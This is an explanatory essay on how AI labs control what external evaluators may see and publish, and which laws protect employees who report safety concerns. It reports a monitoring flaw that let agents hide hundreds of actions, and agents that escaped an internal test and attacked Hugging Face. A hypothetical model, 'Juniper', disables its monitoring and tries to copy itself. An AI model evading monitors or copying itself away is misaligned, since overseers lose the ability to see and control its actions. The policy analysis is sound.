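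OpenAI had already run a smaller pilot, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI gave them never left the premises. One of METR's staff had earlier spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring systems in a similar way, according to METR's list of publications.

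AI labs worry that the evaluators they let in could take secrets to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The labs have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Evaluators also have to keep intruders out of their own systems. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

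### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Evaluators don't have the right to publish a secret just because they have seen it. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

The summer pilot also restricted disclosure. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They couldn't disclose these redactions on their own. Hindustan Times reports that METR later said OpenAI had redacted some findings, so OpenAI presumably agreed to that disclosure.

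Some of this secrecy was reasonable. The researchers had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and publishing the details before OpenAI fixed the problem could have helped someone exploit it. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

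Anthropic's final terms with METR were more generous than those of OpenAI's pilot:

| Arrangement | What the lab controls | What the evaluator may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, July to August 2026 | Redactions to a broad public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | Narrowly defined redactions, but no veto over findings | METR can disclose them and question them publicly |
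| OpenAI and Apollo Research, from November 2026 | Redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic gives newer partners less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

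METR's arrangement soon produced a difficult case in November, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

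Even a narrow rule can remove most of the evidence when the subject is how a lab makes faster progress. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but can't judge which interpretation is right.

### When an employee wants to talk to an evaluator

OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire give assessors access to some internal resources. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data and discussions with the researchers responsible for the work. Each assessor receives only what OpenAI has agreed to share for that assessment.

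Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That makes Apollo a poor channel for an employee who is worried about their managers. OpenAI points out that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

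Apollo also can't publish a finding based only on what an employee told it. It must establish the finding independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it, as thezvi describes. This protects readers from an employee's mistake, but OpenAI can decline to confirm something embarrassing. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company being examined shouldn't have so much say over who examines it and whom they interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support the objection. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic had also acknowledged the lack of standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded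 evaluation* (2026), which announced its partnership with the consultancy.

Employees need to know what they may discuss, with whom, and through which channel before they speak to an outsider. According to Financial Express, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that their former colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to do with outside experts. A lab could largely prevent this confusion by giving staff a written list of approved evaluators, subjects and channels.

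### The 2024 exit agreements and the Right to Warn

AI companies normally require employees to sign confidentiality agreements, which typically forbid them from disclosing internal information, including names and plans that might not qualify as trade secrets. A company can usually dismiss or sue someone who breaks the agreement, but it can't use the agreement to stop every report to the authorities. For example, a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to impede people from reporting possible securities law violations to the commission.

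Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements that not only protected its secrets but also barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity. Such a promise can silence someone who doesn't intend to reveal secrets, because even an opinion based on public information might break it.

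The agreements became public in May 2024. Altman later wrote that OpenAI had removed the clauses that required silence and let it revoke stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

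- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture that lets staff voice concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

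OpenAI met part of the first request by changing its exit agreements. Apollo's terms as an embedded evaluator do not give most OpenAI staff the anonymous channel described in the second. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate some leaks to the press. California has since passed a law that covers certain dangers even when no one has broken a law.

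### Which laws protect a report

An employee who reports a concern could be sued for disclosing a trade secret, sued for breach of contract, or fired. A law may protect against one of these but not the others.

| Law | Who is covered | What concern qualifies | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including contractors | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
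| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, trainees, and former and prospective staff | A breach of the AI Act | Internal channels or the competent authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
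| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a serious danger or a security weakness | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company who can act |

**Trade-secret immunity** dates from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects a person from liability under federal and state trade-secret law, but only if they disclose the secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue the employee under the Act, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees.

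The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a system to obtain a document, and it doesn't itself stop an employer from dismissing someone. It may also not cover an employee who reports a danger that isn't illegal.

**SB 53**, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They can't punish covered employees for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

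The threshold for danger is high, though. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but doesn't have to prove it.

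SB 53 also leaves out most of a lab's staff. An engineer who maintains data centres and sees an alarming test result probably isn't responsible for assessing or managing the risk. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code may still protect that engineer, since it covers employees generally when they report a suspected violation of law to a public authority or a manager who can deal with it. The engineer's claim to protection is weaker if the danger breaks no law.

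**The EU's rules** cover more people and allow more kinds of disclosure. The Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Someone who reasonably believes their information is true can report it internally or go straight to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has its own reporting tool. If disclosing a trade secret is necessary to reveal the breach, the directive treats the disclosure as lawful.

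But the report must concern a breach, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, so an alarming internal experiment might not count as one. Each member state also implements the directive through its own law, and an employee who works only in San Francisco can't assume that those laws protect them.

**The AI Whistleblower Protection Act** would let staff across the United States complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation, and then go to court if the department took too long. It would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, so a warning like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about espionage might qualify. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it, so employees can't yet rely on it.

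### One employee and three recipients

Suppose Nora tests models for dangerous behaviour at a large lab in San Francisco. A new model, codenamed Juniper, repeatedly disables the software monitoring it and tries to copy itself to other computers. The lab then publishes a statement that its tests found no sign of models evading control. Nora has seen the results and thinks the statement is false.

Nora first reports this in confidence to California's Attorney General. SB 53 covers her because her job is to assess such risks, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. She therefore has a suspected violation to report, even if officials later decide the lab made an honest mistake. If her evidence contains trade secrets, the federal immunity should protect her from a trade-secret claim.

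Nora can also mention the codename "Juniper" to help the Attorney General's officials ask for the right records, though it doesn't describe the danger. She should be more careful about sending them the model's full design, because the immunity covers disclosures made solely to report the violation. The test results, the published statement and the names of the relevant files might be enough.

Nora then tells an evaluator. If the lab has embedded the evaluator and allows staff to discuss test results with it, she is authorised to do this. She may also be able to use the codename, since an evaluator with access to internal systems will probably come across it. But if the lab has excluded architectures from what staff may discuss with the evaluator, explaining Juniper's design would break its rules.

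Nora could lose her job for having the same conversation without permission. A private evaluator isn't one of the recipients listed in SB 53, and it isn't a government official or her lawyer. The federal immunity does cover a disclosure made "indirectly" to an official, so Nora might argue that she expected the evaluator to pass her report on. This would be a considerable risk, especially if the evaluator intended to publish it. Reporting to the Attorney General first doesn't authorise her to tell other people.

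Finally, Nora gives a reporter the test results and the codename. Neither the main American laws in the table nor the federal bill would protect this. The reporter may be able to keep her identity secret, but that wouldn't make the disclosure lawful. If the lab identifies her, it could dismiss her for breaching confidentiality, although she might argue that the real reason was her protected report to the Attorney General.

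Nora might have a better case for talking to the press if she worked in the lab's Paris office. European rules can protect a public disclosure if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months, or within six if the case justifies it. They can also protect someone who reasonably believes that a breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Nora would still need to show that the lab had probably breached the AI Act.

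Even then, the codename would be the hardest part to justify, because readers can understand that a lab concealed a failed safety test without learning that the model is called Juniper. If Nora told the reporter only the codename and a launch date, with no evidence of wrongdoing, none of these laws would protect her in either city.

### Does secrecy make AI safer?

Secrecy serves a lab's commercial interests, but it can also benefit the public. If a rival or a hostile state learns how to train a more capable model, it may build one without adequate safeguards. Even a leak with few details can help a rival, because someone who hears that a technique worked knows it is worth trying.

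Even a false report could do harm, because rivals who believed they were falling behind could start the race that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about after the Astra story.

Secrecy might delay a race towards a technique, but a race can also start in secret. If three labs each suspect that the others are adopting less readable reasoning, all three may adopt it without any leak. It would then be hard for them to agree to stop without telling one another something about what they were doing.

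The case for disclosure is that people can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. Regulators won't ask for the results of a test they have never heard of, and outside researchers can't look for mistakes in it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it isn't enough for evaluators to check a company's claims in private. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so they need to see the evidence to develop reliable standards. The public also learns little from hearing that a result reassured one expert if another could interpret it differently.

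Outsiders can sometimes find the evidence themselves. After Astra's release, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", which he found extremely concerning, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). But outsiders can't test a model they can't use, and finding a problem after release can be too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

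These arguments apply very differently to names, safety findings and designs.

A codename rarely needs to become public for safety reasons, so the public-interest case for leaking one is weak, even if the leak is harmless. A codename can help a regulator or evaluator find the right documents, but Nora can give it to them privately. Publishing it does little direct harm, although it makes other information easier to find.

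The case for publishing safety findings is much stronger. A lab can disclose that a model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 100 tests without explaining how it trained the model. The 2025 paper on readable reasoning, which Pachocki co-wrote, recommended that developers publish this kind of information about how well people can monitor their models. Exceptions, such as an unfixed security flaw, usually justify a delay rather than permanent secrecy.

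Regulators can receive more detail than the public. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report must cover evaluations, safeguards and external evaluators' reports, and include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can then examine some of the evidence themselves, rather than rely entirely on the company's summary.

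A design is the most useful of the three to a rival, and the public can rarely do much with it, but evaluators sometimes need it. If a new architecture lets a model hide its reasoning, evaluators who understand the architecture can design better tests and judge whether the problem will get worse in larger models. Anthropic's blanket exclusion therefore seems too broad to me. The company could let two or three METR employees see the relevant part of a design on a computer that stays in its office, and still keep the design out of the published report.

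METR's November assessment is a harder case, because most of the evidence about risk was also commercially valuable. Publishing everything might have helped other labs speed up their research, which was part of the danger METR was investigating. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the redacted evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusions. That would give the public a check on METR's judgement without revealing the methods to rivals.
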